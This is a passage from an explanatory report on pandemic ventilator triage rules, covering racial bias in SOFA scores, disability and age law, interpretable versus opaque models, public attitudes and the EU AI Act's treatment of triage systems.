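These counts are probably too high, because they come from comparing averages. A rule that aims to save the most lives has to compare the patients near the cut-off, where the choice is made. The 15.6% are the Black patients who scored 6 or 7, and 9.4% of them died, compared with 11.1% of white patients with those scores. In this range the death rate rises by three or four percentage points for each SOFA point, so the gap equals about half a point. Adjusting for the hospital would widen it somewhat, but hardly to two points. Above a score of 8, the table gives no clear reason to move the cut-off.

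Other large studies found errors in the same direction. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably allocating resources during crises*, studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients, and it wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. LAPS2, the score that Pittsburgh's drafters preferred, had a higher AUC (0.76 against 0.68) and better calibration, but it erred in the same direction. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. Its evidence overlaps with that of Miller and colleagues because both used the same American database.

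Age explains some of the error. In the records of Miller and colleagues, Black patients were on average nearly eight years younger than white patients, and SOFA does not include age. After the team adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, the difference by race shrank but did not disappear. Hermsen and colleagues tested the effect of age on patients who mostly had COVID-19. In their Chicago hospitals, 20.5% of Black patients on life support died. A model using SOFA alone predicted 23.6%, and one that also used age predicted 22.7%. Among white patients, 25.9% died, and the models predicted 22.9% without age and 24.6% with it. Adding age removed more than half of the error for white patients and about a third of it for Black patients.

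Evidence from COVID-19 patients is thinner. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, in a sample of 2,320 patients admitted to Yale's hospitals in 2020, Black patients had greater odds than white patients of a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, which analyzed patients from a large academic health system, also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths. This pattern is consistent with miscalibration, although a single system's records could easily miss a real difference in deaths.

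In the study most often cited on the other side, *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, Hayley Gershengorn of the University of Miami and colleagues found no significant association between race or ethnicity and priority score among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues reply that equal priority is not enough. In their own data, the two groups had the same median score but different death rates.

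### A working priority score in Boston

Nearly all these studies calculated scores long after the patients had left, but the Boston-area study used scores produced during a surge. From 13 April to 22 May 2020, redeployed nurses in six hospitals scored intensive-care patients in case the ventilators ran out, which never happened.

The score followed Massachusetts guidelines, which added points for SOFA and for longer-term outlook, much as White and Lo's framework did. Patients with totals of 6 to 8 had the lowest priority. The state's first guidelines, of 7 April, based the points for longer-term outlook on chronic illnesses. Advocates objected that these are more common among minority and disabled patients, and on 20 April the state replaced them with a doctor's estimate of life expectancy. The hospitals made the change on 28 April, and doctors then judged whether a patient would probably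 live more than one year and whether the patient would probably live more than five.

Of the 498 patients with complete scores, 79 were Black. Twelve of the 79 (15.2%) fell into the lowest group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%). This difference was only just statistically significant (P = .046), and the difference between Black and white patients was not (P = .07). If two of the 12 had scored a point or so better, the first difference would not have been significant either. The SOFA, chronic illness and life expectancy points did not individually differ significantly by race, so it is unclear from the study whether the state's revision helped.

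Black patients ranked lower because more of them were very ill, and the score does not seem to have been miscalibrated. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients, and a calibration test found no significant error in either group. Priority did not differ by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it. A more accurate score would not answer this second kind of complaint.

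The Boston team then simulated a shortage among the 244 patients on ventilators. The table compares the score with a random lottery that refused the same number of people.

| Who gets a ventilator | Refused | Excess deaths, priority score | Excess deaths, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority group only | 140 | 76 | 88 |
| Highest and intermediate groups | 30 | 8 | 23 |

In the severe shortage, the score led to 18 excess deaths among the 41 Black patients (44%) and 58 among the 203 other patients (29%). In the milder shortage, it led to 2 and 6 excess deaths respectively, too few to compare. The lottery led to 12 to 15 more deaths overall than the score, and no racial group consistently did better under it. With only 41 Black patients, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

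### Corrections and what they cost

The narrowest correction is to change the kidney score. A hospital can leave creatinine out, which reduced the racial miscalibration in the analysis by Ashana and colleagues, or cap the points for patients with chronic kidney disease. With a cap of 2, the patient with a creatinine of 3.6 and 5 points from other organs drops from 8 to 7 and moves into the red category. The cap applies to kidney patients of every race, so staff don't have to record race to use it. It leads to more deaths only if the points it removes were a good guide to survival. At Montefiore, where kidney disease was twice as common among the patients who died as among survivors, a cap would probably have discarded useful information.

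Separate cut-offs by race, such as the 2 points that Miller and colleagues calculated, would correct the error more directly. The University of Pittsburgh drafters rejected any use of an individual's race because of "major legal and political barriers". They chose the Area Deprivation Index instead, which combines 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and housing for areas of about 1,500 people. Staff enter the patient's address in an online calculator, which takes less than a minute. Patients from the three most deprived tenths of areas get an adjustment to their score.

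The death rates in the table of SOFA scores give a rough estimate of the lives lost to such an adjustment. One point is equivalent to one SOFA band. Among white patients in those records, 3.8% died in Pennsylvania's top band and 12.4% in the next. Each time the adjustment gives a ventilator to a patient from the second band instead of one from the first, the expected loss is about 0.09 lives. If the adjustment only creates a tie and a lottery settles it, the expected loss is half that.

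Adjusting scores for neighbourhood deprivation may also bring little benefit. Ross-Driscoll, Esper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Approaches to Improve Equity in Critical Care Resource Allocation*, tested the adjustment on 3,246 intensive-care patients at four Atlanta hospitals, just over half of them Black. With the cut-off at a score of 3, subtracting a point for deprivation moved 49 Black and 16 white patients into the higher priority group. Removing the points for a probable death within five years moved 236 Black and 197 white patients, but changed the racial balance less. Black and white patients had similar scores to begin with, and no version of the rule produced a significant difference by race. Doctors' estimates of life expectancy were missing for 36.6% of patients, which weakens the result. The adjustment could do more in a city where race and neighbourhood deprivation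 are more closely linked.

Reserved places leave every patient's score unchanged. Pathak, Sönmez and Ünver, in *Improving Ventilator Rationing Through Collaboration With Experts on Resource Allocation*, propose dividing the ventilators into categories, each with its own order of priority. Reserves have been used before where people disagreed about principles. Since 2014, American rules have reserved the best 20% of deceased donors' kidneys for the patients expected to benefit most, and Congress created a reserve of 20,000 work visas for people with advanced degrees.

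The order in which staff fill reserved and open places can decide whether a reserve has any effect. Suppose there are ten ventilators, two of them reserved for people from deprived areas, and that when patients are ranked by chance of survival, numbers 2, 5, 9, 11 and 13 come from such areas. With no reserve, the top ten patients get the ventilators, including three from deprived areas (2, 5 and 9). If staff fill the two reserved places first, patients 2 and 5 take them, the other eight ventilators go to the best-ranked remaining patients, and the same ten people are treated. If staff fill the eight open places first, patients 1 to 8 take those, and 9 and 11 take the reserved ones. Four patients from deprived areas are then treated instead of three, and patient 10 goes without. Patient 11's chance of survival may be only slightly lower than patient 10's, but the difference in prognosis grows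 as a larger reserve reaches further down the list.

A plain lottery ignores predicted survival, and in Boston it would have led to more deaths than any other correction whose effect on deaths was measured. In a commentary on the Boston study, summarised in CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority in ICU triage*, Gershengorn argued against abandoning triage policies because the alternatives are unweighted lotteries, first-come-first-served or rationing that favours people with money and connections. A weighted lottery among patients with similar prospects, like Oregon's, still makes most of the use of prediction and leads to fewer deaths than a plain lottery.

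### Disability and the law

In March 2020 disabled people's organisations filed complaints with the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services about the triage rules in Washington State, Alabama, Tennessee and other states. On 28 March the office reminded hospitals that disability law still applied in an emergency, and that they could not refuse care because of stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's quality of life or worth.

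Alabama's 2010 plan named severe intellectual disability and advanced dementia as reasons to withhold a ventilator. On 8 April 2020 the state agreed to withdraw the plan and not to use similar exclusions or age cut-offs. A week later Pennsylvania, which had followed White and Lo, removed its list of specific conditions. The Pittsburgh model went further by ignoring life expectancy beyond one year. It gives a patient expected to live three more years the same priority as one expected to live 30, so a life-shortening disability lowers a patient's priority only if the patient is expected to die within a year.

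Tennessee's settlement of June 2020 has the widest consequences for newer rules. The state agreed to adjust SOFA scores where a disability affects them, for example when a patient who could never speak loses points on the Glasgow Coma Scale. It also agreed that hospitals would not give patients lower priority because their age or disability meant they would need more resources or more time on a ventilator. Savulescu and colleagues treated length of use as one of the less contentious criteria, but ISP-LU would count a longer time on the ventilator against a patient whose muscle disease slows recovery. A hospital could try to predict ventilator days from the acute illness alone, but the index would then lose some of the accuracy that makes it attractive.

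These settlements bound only the states that made them. In May 2024 the department issued a national rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. Under the rule, hospitals that receive federal money may not deny or limit treatment because of bias about a disability, or because they believe that the patient will be a burden on others or that a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not use methods of valuing treatment that discount extra years of life because of a disability. Doctors can still judge whether a treatment will work for an individual patient, so a predicted chance of surviving the current illness seems to remain a lawful ground for ranking. Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn the rule in September 2024, mainly over other provisions.

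A second rule of May 2024, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or not, so it applies to both a paper SOFA chart and a neural network. Since 1 May 2025 hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but not the section on decision tools.

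The duty to look for problems depends on a tool's inputs, but the error that Miller and colleagues found comes from a score that doesn't use race as an input. A hospital that adds age to SOFA, which improves its calibration for Black patients, clearly has to review the tool, while a hospital that uses SOFA alone could argue that it has less to review. The general ban on discrimination applies to both.

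In Germany, nine people with disabilities and chronic illnesses filed a constitutional complaint that nothing protected them if doctors had to ration intensive care. On 16 December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature's failure to act breached the constitution's ban on disadvantaging disabled people. Parliament responded in late 2022 by adding a section to the Infection Protection Act that let doctors rank patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival and required two experienced specialists to agree on each decision. Doctors could count other illnesses only if these greatly reduced that chance.

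The statute also barred doctors from giving a patient's ventilator to someone else while the patient still needed it. Nearly all the rationing in the 2023 simulation of New York's rule came after time trials, so German hospitals would have lost the main way American rules free up machines. Intensive-care and emergency doctors challenged the statute as an interference with their profession. In a decision published in November 2025, the Constitutional Court struck down the statute's central provisions because the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass them. The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands, and the 16 states are now mainly responsible for writing the rules.

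### Whether age should count

Two arguments support using age, and they lead to different rules. The first is that age helps predict survival. In ventilated COVID-19 patients, age predicted death better than SOFA did, though adding age has not improved every rule researchers tested. On this argument, doctors may count age for the same reason they may count creatinine, which is that it predicts death, and an 80-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same predicted chance of survival should have the same priority.

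The other argument, which philosophers often call "fair innings," is about fairness. Dying young is a severe disadvantage because the person has had the least opportunity to live through life's stages. On this view, a younger patient gets priority even when both patients have equal chances. The Pittsburgh drafters use the argument to break ties, giving priority to a 45-year-old over an 85-year-old with a similar score. They deny that this is hostile to older people, since everyone who reaches 85 was once 45 and would have had the same priority then.

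The Pittsburgh drafters add that age priority would help groups that other parts of a rule disadvantage. Black and Hispanic patients were entering hospital with COVID-19 and dying of it at younger ages than white patients, and people with conditions such as Down syndrome or cystic fibrosis also face the risk earlier in life. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect by race and ethnicity in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care through Simulation*, the preprint of their Rochester study. Compared with a lottery, ranking by age bands saved about 100 more lives per thousand Black patients, 143 per thousand Hispanic patients and 4 per thousand white patients. New York's rule saved 10 to 17 more per thousand in each group.

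Herington and colleagues call it "levelling down" to choose New York's rule because its results are more even, since Black and Hispanic patients would miss out on large gains for little benefit to white patients. The term fits only loosely, because white patients would do worse under age bands. For the numbers of patients in the Rochester records, moving from New York's rule to age bands would mean about 68 fewer deaths among Black and Hispanic patients and about 26 more among white patients. Age bands are therefore the better choice if the aim is to save lives.

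The main objections to using age concern the older patients, who make up most of those who lose out. An 85-year-old wants to go on living as much as a 45-year-old does, and ranking them by age ignores that. In the Chicago simulation, ranking the youngest first left patients aged 80 or over with almost no chance of treatment. New York's three bands leave so many ties that age would decide most cases even if it were used only as a tiebreaker. The fair innings argument is also based on how many years people have lived, not on what those years were like. Someone who has spent 70 years in poverty and illness has not obviously had a better innings than a healthy and prosperous 50-year-old.

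The objection is weaker when age is used as a predictor, because every predictor treats people according to what happened to others like them. It still has some force because age is visible, nobody can change it, and many older people have been refused treatment on assumptions about their age that had nothing to do with their prospects. Unlike age bands, a model that uses age along with organ failure and chronic illness can at least rank a fit 80-year-old above a very sick 60-year-old.

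American law makes a similar distinction. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in federally funded programmes, but the health department's regulations let a programme use age to approximate another characteristic that it has to measure, if measuring it directly for each person is impractical. A hospital could argue that the chance of survival is such a characteristic. Fair innings would be harder to defend this way, because it treats age itself as the reason for priority. Herington and colleagues describe the legal status of age-based rules as uncertain.

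The German statute, by contrast, listed age among the criteria that do not affect short-term survival, but it does for COVID-19 patients on ventilators. Doctors applying the statute would have had to estimate a patient's chances of survival without using one of the best predictors.

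## Why clinicians and ethicists ask for rules that staff can explain

People need to know whether a triage rule uses age before they can argue about whether it should. New York's rule fits on a page, so anyone can see that it uses age only to break a tie between a child and an adult. The neural network that Li and colleagues trained uses 38 measurements. Even if its designers left age out, kidney function and chronic illness could still provide much of the same information, and a critic would have to run tests to find out how older patients fared.

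*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* gives the need for public debate as a reason to insist on an interpretable rule, meaning one whose own steps a clinician can read and apply. Ethicists disagree about inputs such as age, so the public has to be able to debate a rule before hospitals use it. Clinicians and ethicists also want staff to be able to apply the rule under stress and catch its errors, families to hear the reasons for a refusal, and patients to have a way to appeal. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and a hospital could meet a few of the demands with an opaque model.

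### Transparency and fair procedure

Crisis-care ethics treats transparency as a duty. Han and Koch list it among the five principles behind the New York guidelines. The other four are distributive justice and the duties to care for patients, steward resources and plan ahead.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked out what such a duty involves in the late 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to cover. They began from the fact that reasonable people disagree about rationing. One person would save the most lives and another would give everyone an equal chance, and no argument seems likely to settle the matter. Daniels and Sabin concluded that people could still accept a decision as legitimate if the procedure was fair. They called their standard "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions:

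- Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet patients' needs with limited resources.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge decisions, and decision-makers change them in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone checks that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

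A hospital using ISP-LU could publish its formula and give a reason for the rule as a whole, which is that it ranks patients by expected survivors per ventilator-day. But if the forecasts came from an opaque model, the hospital could not explain why two patients got different forecasts, and nobody outside could judge whether the differences rested on relevant facts.

Still, a hospital can keep a readable rule secret. Between May and July 2021, MacMartin, Zeng and colleagues interviewed 25 American professionals who had planned for ventilator shortages, nearly all of them at academic institutions, for *'The burden of wanting to make it right'*. Of these planners, 64% said that their institution had an approved ventilator policy. Some had been ordered not to discuss or publish on the subject, and only a few had asked the public for comments. Consultation was more common in state plans, at least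 on paper. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, found that 21 of 31 provided for continuing work with communities and health-care providers.

Officials can also exaggerate how complex a rule is. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a hospital scheme for COVID-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline staff. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Publishing the formula beforehand would probably have exposed the mistake.

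### Applying a rule under pressure

Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that triage rules need to be simple because staff use them in stressful and complicated situations. This is a weak argument if the concern is arithmetic, because a computer can apply a rule with 38 inputs as easily as one with six, and some of the institutions in MacMartin's interviews had built allocation tools into their electronic records and rehearsed with them. Simplicity matters more when data are missing, because a doctor who can read the rule knows how an unmeasured bilirubin affects the total.

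Consistency is a good reason to have a fixed rule, but it doesn't require a readable one. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, nine senior physicians assessed 40 case descriptions, and their priorities agreed better when they used the algorithm (kappa 0.61) than when they relied on intuition. Physicians in *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak* described a deep sense of injustice when selection criteria shifted or colleagues interpreted them differently. This is a concern for any plan to retrain a model every few weeks during a surge.

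Staff might not carry out any rule, even one they can explain. Most of MacMartin's planners thought they had done the best they could with the content of their policies, but many doubted that their institutions would ever use them. Their main reasons were legal liability, the institution's reputation and the emotional burden on staff. A readable rule does little about the first two. If a hospital never invokes its rule, clinicians have to make the choices at the bedside. *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* reports that they had to make difficult allocation decisions there even where nobody had declared a crisis. A somewhat less accurate rule that staff will use is better than a more accurate one that they avoid, but no study seems to have measured how much opacity adds to their reluctance.

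### Catching errors

A doctor who sees the SOFA components can immediately recognize when a patient's kidney points come from long-standing disease rather than the present infection. If an opaque model gives such a patient a low chance of survival, the doctor can't tell whether the prediction reflects a real danger or an old condition counted as a new one.

Spotting an error helps only if the doctor may act on it, but every exception can also let personal bias back in. To limit that bias, New York keeps the triage officer away from the patient. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) examines how clinicians cope with such an arrangement. Between December 2020 and February 2021, 41 clinicians and ethicists in Washington State took part in 12 simulations, using a short sheet of facts to assign each anonymous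 patient to one of five prognostic categories. The researchers interviewed 21 of the participants afterwards.

Although the process was open to the participants, many were still uneasy. One ethicist and nurse objected that "somebody else has already decided for us what the relevant information is". Another participant didn't know whether age was supposed to count. A critical care physician said that the team had tended to put uncertain patients in the higher category, which in a real shortage would create more ties at the top. For an emergency physician, knowing who had written the rule and how mattered as much as being able to read it. That physician trusted the sheet more after learning that 70 to 100 physicians from different specialties had contributed to it.

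### Reasons for families and grounds for appeal

Under the Montefiore tree, a doctor could tell a family that their relative's score was 10 after 48 hours and that the hospital withdraws ventilators at scores of 10 or more. The family can check both facts. If they ask why the limit is 10, the doctor can say only that a computer found that this cut-off worked best on the records of 807 patients. Staff can understand every step of a rule and still be unable to defend its numbers, so families need both a clear account of the rule and evidence that it works.

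It is also unclear who would explain a triage decision to the family. An emergency physician in the Washington simulations thought the triage team might have to do it, since the patient's own doctor has a duty to the patient first. Triage team members who had never met the patient could explain little beyond the rule.

Whether appeals require rules that staff can explain depends on what an appeal may challenge. New York allows a family to object only to a procedural or technical error. Staff could largely handle such appeals with an opaque model, because they can check each input and run the calculation again. Daniels and Sabin's condition is broader. It would let the patient's doctor argue that the kidney points are misleading in this case, which the doctor can do only by seeing how those points affected the result.

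The strongest evidence for readable rules comes from cases where people challenged a whole rule. In 2020 disabled people's organisations could object to Alabama's plan because it named the conditions that would count against a patient, and the state withdrew it within weeks. If those conditions had been encoded in the weights of a neural network, the groups might have learned of them only by studying which patients had been refused ventilators, after those patients had died.

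### The gain that would justify withdrawing a ventilator

No patient loses a ventilator under first-come-first-served, whereas New York's rule and the Montefiore tree both work mainly by withdrawing ventilators. A patient who loses a ventilator nearly always dies, so anyone who proposes withdrawal should have to show that it saves more lives than leaving the ventilators where they are. Members of the public in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* reasoned similarly. Some rejected withdrawal entirely, but participants generally accepted it if the patient was not improving significantly and the ventilator might save someone else, and they felt that a fixed time frame would make it less arbitrary.

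A new rule also has to beat the official guideline, because that is what hospitals would otherwise use. MacMartin and colleagues report that in some states legal protection for staff depended on adopting the state's policy, so departing from it could leave staff without that protection.

A triage rule needs to be compared with both first-come-first-served and New York's rule. At Montefiore, New York's rule saved hardly any more lives than first-come-first-served, so another rule could beat New York's and still barely justify withdrawing ventilators from patients. With 180 ventilators, the tree excluded about 17 people for each life it saved beyond first-come-first-served, which also turns people away, but only on arrival. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, New York's rule excludes more patients than the tree. If that was true with 180 ventilators, New York's rule excluded at least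 80 people for each extra life saved.

Since a prospective trial would be unethical, this evidence has to come from simulations, which rest on many assumptions. Readable rules make that evidence easier to examine. Doctors can compare the decision tree with New York's rule, find the patients on whom the two disagree, such as someone whose score stays at 9, and ask whether the records justify the difference.

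### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A hospital with an opaque model could still give families explanations by fitting a simple model that imitates the opaque one, or by using software that estimates how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. With an interpretable rule, staff need neither method, because they can describe the steps that produced the decision.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for interpretable models in the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasoned that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. Suppose a network excludes 190 patients, and a small decision tree used to explain its decisions matches 95% of those exclusions.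 About ten families would then hear a reason that did not account for the decision.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. When the data are meaningful measurements, such as blood tests and age, she finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. Researchers can see and correct the faults in a simple model, so "more interpretability leads to better overall accuracy, not worse", as The Next Web (2020) quotes her. The tree at Montefiore saved nearly as many lives as the unrestricted policy, which fits her view. The results of Li and colleagues fit it less well, because much of their network's advantage seems to come from comparing everyone in the hospital at once, which is hard to write as a short rule.

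The philosopher Alex John London argued against a general demand for explanations in medicine in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and trials justified its use. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so London would rather have careful proof that a system is accurate and reliable than a plausible account of its reasoning.

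This reply is weaker for ventilators than for most of medicine. Researchers can check a program that reads X-rays against biopsy results, but they can't run a trial of a triage rule, and nobody finds out whether a refused patient would have lived with a ventilator. The evidence that London would accept in place of an explanation is therefore mostly missing. Aspirin is also given for the patient's own good, whereas a refused patient loses something for the sake of others and has a stronger claim to know why. But London's argument counts heavily against the official rules. A doctor could have explained New York's SOFA bands clearly, yet in the St Louis hospitals they performed little better than chance.

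Two other critiques concern explanations added to opaque models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods may describe a model's general behaviour but can't be relied on for a single patient. A heat map can highlight part of an X-ray without showing what mattered there, so the doctor has to guess. In *Science* the same year, Boris Babic and colleagues warned that explanations from a second, simpler model give a false sense of understanding and don't make doctors more accountable. Both groups agree with Rudin that such explanations are unreliable, but they would focus on testing opaque models thoroughly, while she would replace them.

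*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses a simulation to show how an explanation can do harm by persuading the user to accept a wrong recommendation. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, ran an experiment with 32 anaesthetists and intensive-care physicians in Vienna. Each had four hours to assess 59 critically ill patients from their records. For every patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival in intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then gave a final one. The physicians believed that two AI systems were advising them. Both displayed the same estimate, but one added a chart of the factors supposedly behind it. The researchers had generated the chart's values at random.

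The team measured how far each physician moved towards the advice. A physician who starts at 40%, receives advice of 70% and ends at 50% has moved a third of the way, which gives a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .115). When asked about trust, the physicians who remembered gave the system with the chart a median of 7 out of 10 and the other system 4. A meaningless explanation seems to have raised trust without changing decisions. The trust finding is weaker, because physicians gave those ratings from memory months after the experiments.

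### Whether a regression score counts as interpretable

Nussberger and colleagues consider a regression on a few variables easy to explain in simple language. Grand-Clément and colleagues object that indices built from summary figures, such as the risk of death and length of stay, can hide the clinical features behind them and are hard to explain to staff. This objection holds for a ratio like ISP-LU, but a single regression on a few measurements is easier to explain, because staff need only a weighted sum to rank patients and can see how much each measurement contributes.

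Even so, these contributions don't give one definite reason for a result. In the earlier regression example, the model gave an invented 60-year-old a 28% risk of death. The table breaks down that result in two ways, first by comparing each measurement with zero and then by comparing it with the value for a typical patient, also invented, who is 65 with a creatinine of 1.0, an oxygen ratio of 150 and platelets of 200.

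| Measurement | Contribution compared with zero | Contribution compared with the typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age, 60 years | +3.00 | −0.25 |
| Creatinine, 1.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Oxygen ratio, 90 | −0.45 | +0.30 |
| Platelets, 120 | −0.24 | +0.16 |

Age counts most against the patient in the first breakdown, but in the second it counts in the patient's favor and the oxygen ratio counts most against them. A hospital would have to choose the comparison in advance and publish it. The typical patient is the more sensible choice, since nobody has an age and test results of zero.

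A regression can also be opaque in practice if it uses dozens of measurements, splines with several bends, or overlapping tests whose weights have opposite signs. Hermsen and colleagues' combined score of age and SOFA has none of these features, and a nurse could work it out on paper, so it deserves to be called interpretable as much as SOFA does.

Ranking patients on small differences would be harder to defend. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Recommendations for Ethical Allocation of Oncology Medications in Shortage* (2026) tells hospitals to treat patients whose prognoses differ only slightly as morally equivalent. It also rules out age as a criterion in itself but allows doctors to consider it when estimating survival. Under those principles, a regression model could include age, but the hospital would have to group its results into bands.

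### What the public and clinicians prefer

Most people want explanations when they involve no trade-off. Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In one, 84 people rated how important it was for an AI system to be explainable in five uses, including vaccine allocation. On a scale of 1 to 5, ratings were 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high and 0.49 points higher when the resource was scarce. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should mirror human reasoning, reports a study in which people chose among equally accurate systems. In five of 16 areas, including medical allocation, a majority preferred a system designed to reason as a thoughtful person would. For kidney allocation, the three options participants ranked highest were all easy to understand.

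People choose differently when a system has to be less accurate to be explainable. In two of Nussberger's studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people favoured accuracy on average, and slightly more so when stakes were high and resources scarce. But the slider ran from a completely accurate system with no explanation to a completely explainable one with no accuracy, which hardly anyone would want to allocate ventilators. The result doesn't show whether people would accept a rise of 0.7 percentage points in deaths, the increase measured at Montefiore, in exchange for a rule they could read.

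van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time and more realistic options. Two citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 and questioned expert witnesses. They chose among a fully explained system that was less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained one that matched the expert, and an unexplained one that did better.

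| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The kidney vote is the closest to ventilator triage, and the jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation. One juror compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. But in triage, the people denied a ventilator will ask for an explanation. The jurors were also told how accurate each system was, and no hospital could give a comparable figure for a ventilator rule. The votes are good evidence that the public would give up explanations for a large and proven gain in accuracy, but the gain from opaque triage rules is neither large nor proven.

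Public attitudes toward triage algorithms also depend on what people compare them with. In four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore, Bigman et al. (2021) found that participants were more willing to let an algorithm make triage decisions when inequalities in medical outcomes were emphasized.

Clinicians are more cautious about AI when patients are very ill. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, and 44% said they would for critically ill patients in intensive care. Understanding the output raised trust for 79%, and the same share saw a risk in relying on AI too much. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* also wanted explanations, along with validation on local patients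 and their institution's endorsement. In the Vienna experiment, however, even a random chart raised trust, so such answers should be read with caution.

It also suggests that doctors who fall back on their own judgement give more weight to age than to scores. The Vienna physicians rated the patient's age as the strongest influence on their estimates, at 8.9 out of 10, and calculated scores at 3.8. A rule may leave age out of the calculation, but doctors who distrust the rule and override it are likely to bring age back without saying so.

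The problem of added explanations is most severe with language models, because they can write a fluent justification for almost any choice, and it may not match how they reached it. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, tested six models on mass-casualty dilemmas. Most did consistently better than guessing, but adding ethical principles to their instructions made them worse. Newer models may handle this better, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a model will follow a published protocol just because the protocol is in its instructions. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* puts triage in its highest-risk tier, where it would limit the models to supervised research and pilot projects.

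Researchers can test an opaque system for bias without knowing how it reaches its decisions. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 model make 30,618 choices between pairs of patients with the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, while varying eight demographic and social attributes. A health department could require a test like this before approving a triage system, but the test can't explain an individual decision to a patient's family.

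### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's 2024 AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. The same entry covers systems that sort emergency calls and dispatch ambulances, so it may not extend to decisions inside an intensive-care unit, though a system that allocates ventilators in a surge seems close to its purpose.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, and keep technical documentation. They must design the system so that it logs its operation, a person can oversee it, and the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee the system and tell patients they are using it. Public hospitals must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. A patient seriously harmed by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and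 the main elements of the decision.

None of these duties requires an interpretable model. A hospital could probably use an opaque one if it could describe the main factors in each decision, and it might describe them using the kind of added explanation that Rudin, Ghassemi and Babic distrust.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The European Parliament approved the changes in mid-June, according to its press notice *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025),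 last updated in October 2026. Triage software that counts as a medical device could fall under the later date. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

The Act defines AI systems as machine-based systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes rules that people alone have written for a computer to carry out automatically. New York's SOFA cut-offs therefore seem to fall outside this definition, however poorly they predict death. The Montefiore tree is harder to classify because a computer derived its cut-offs from patient records, but staff can apply them from a printed card without a machine.
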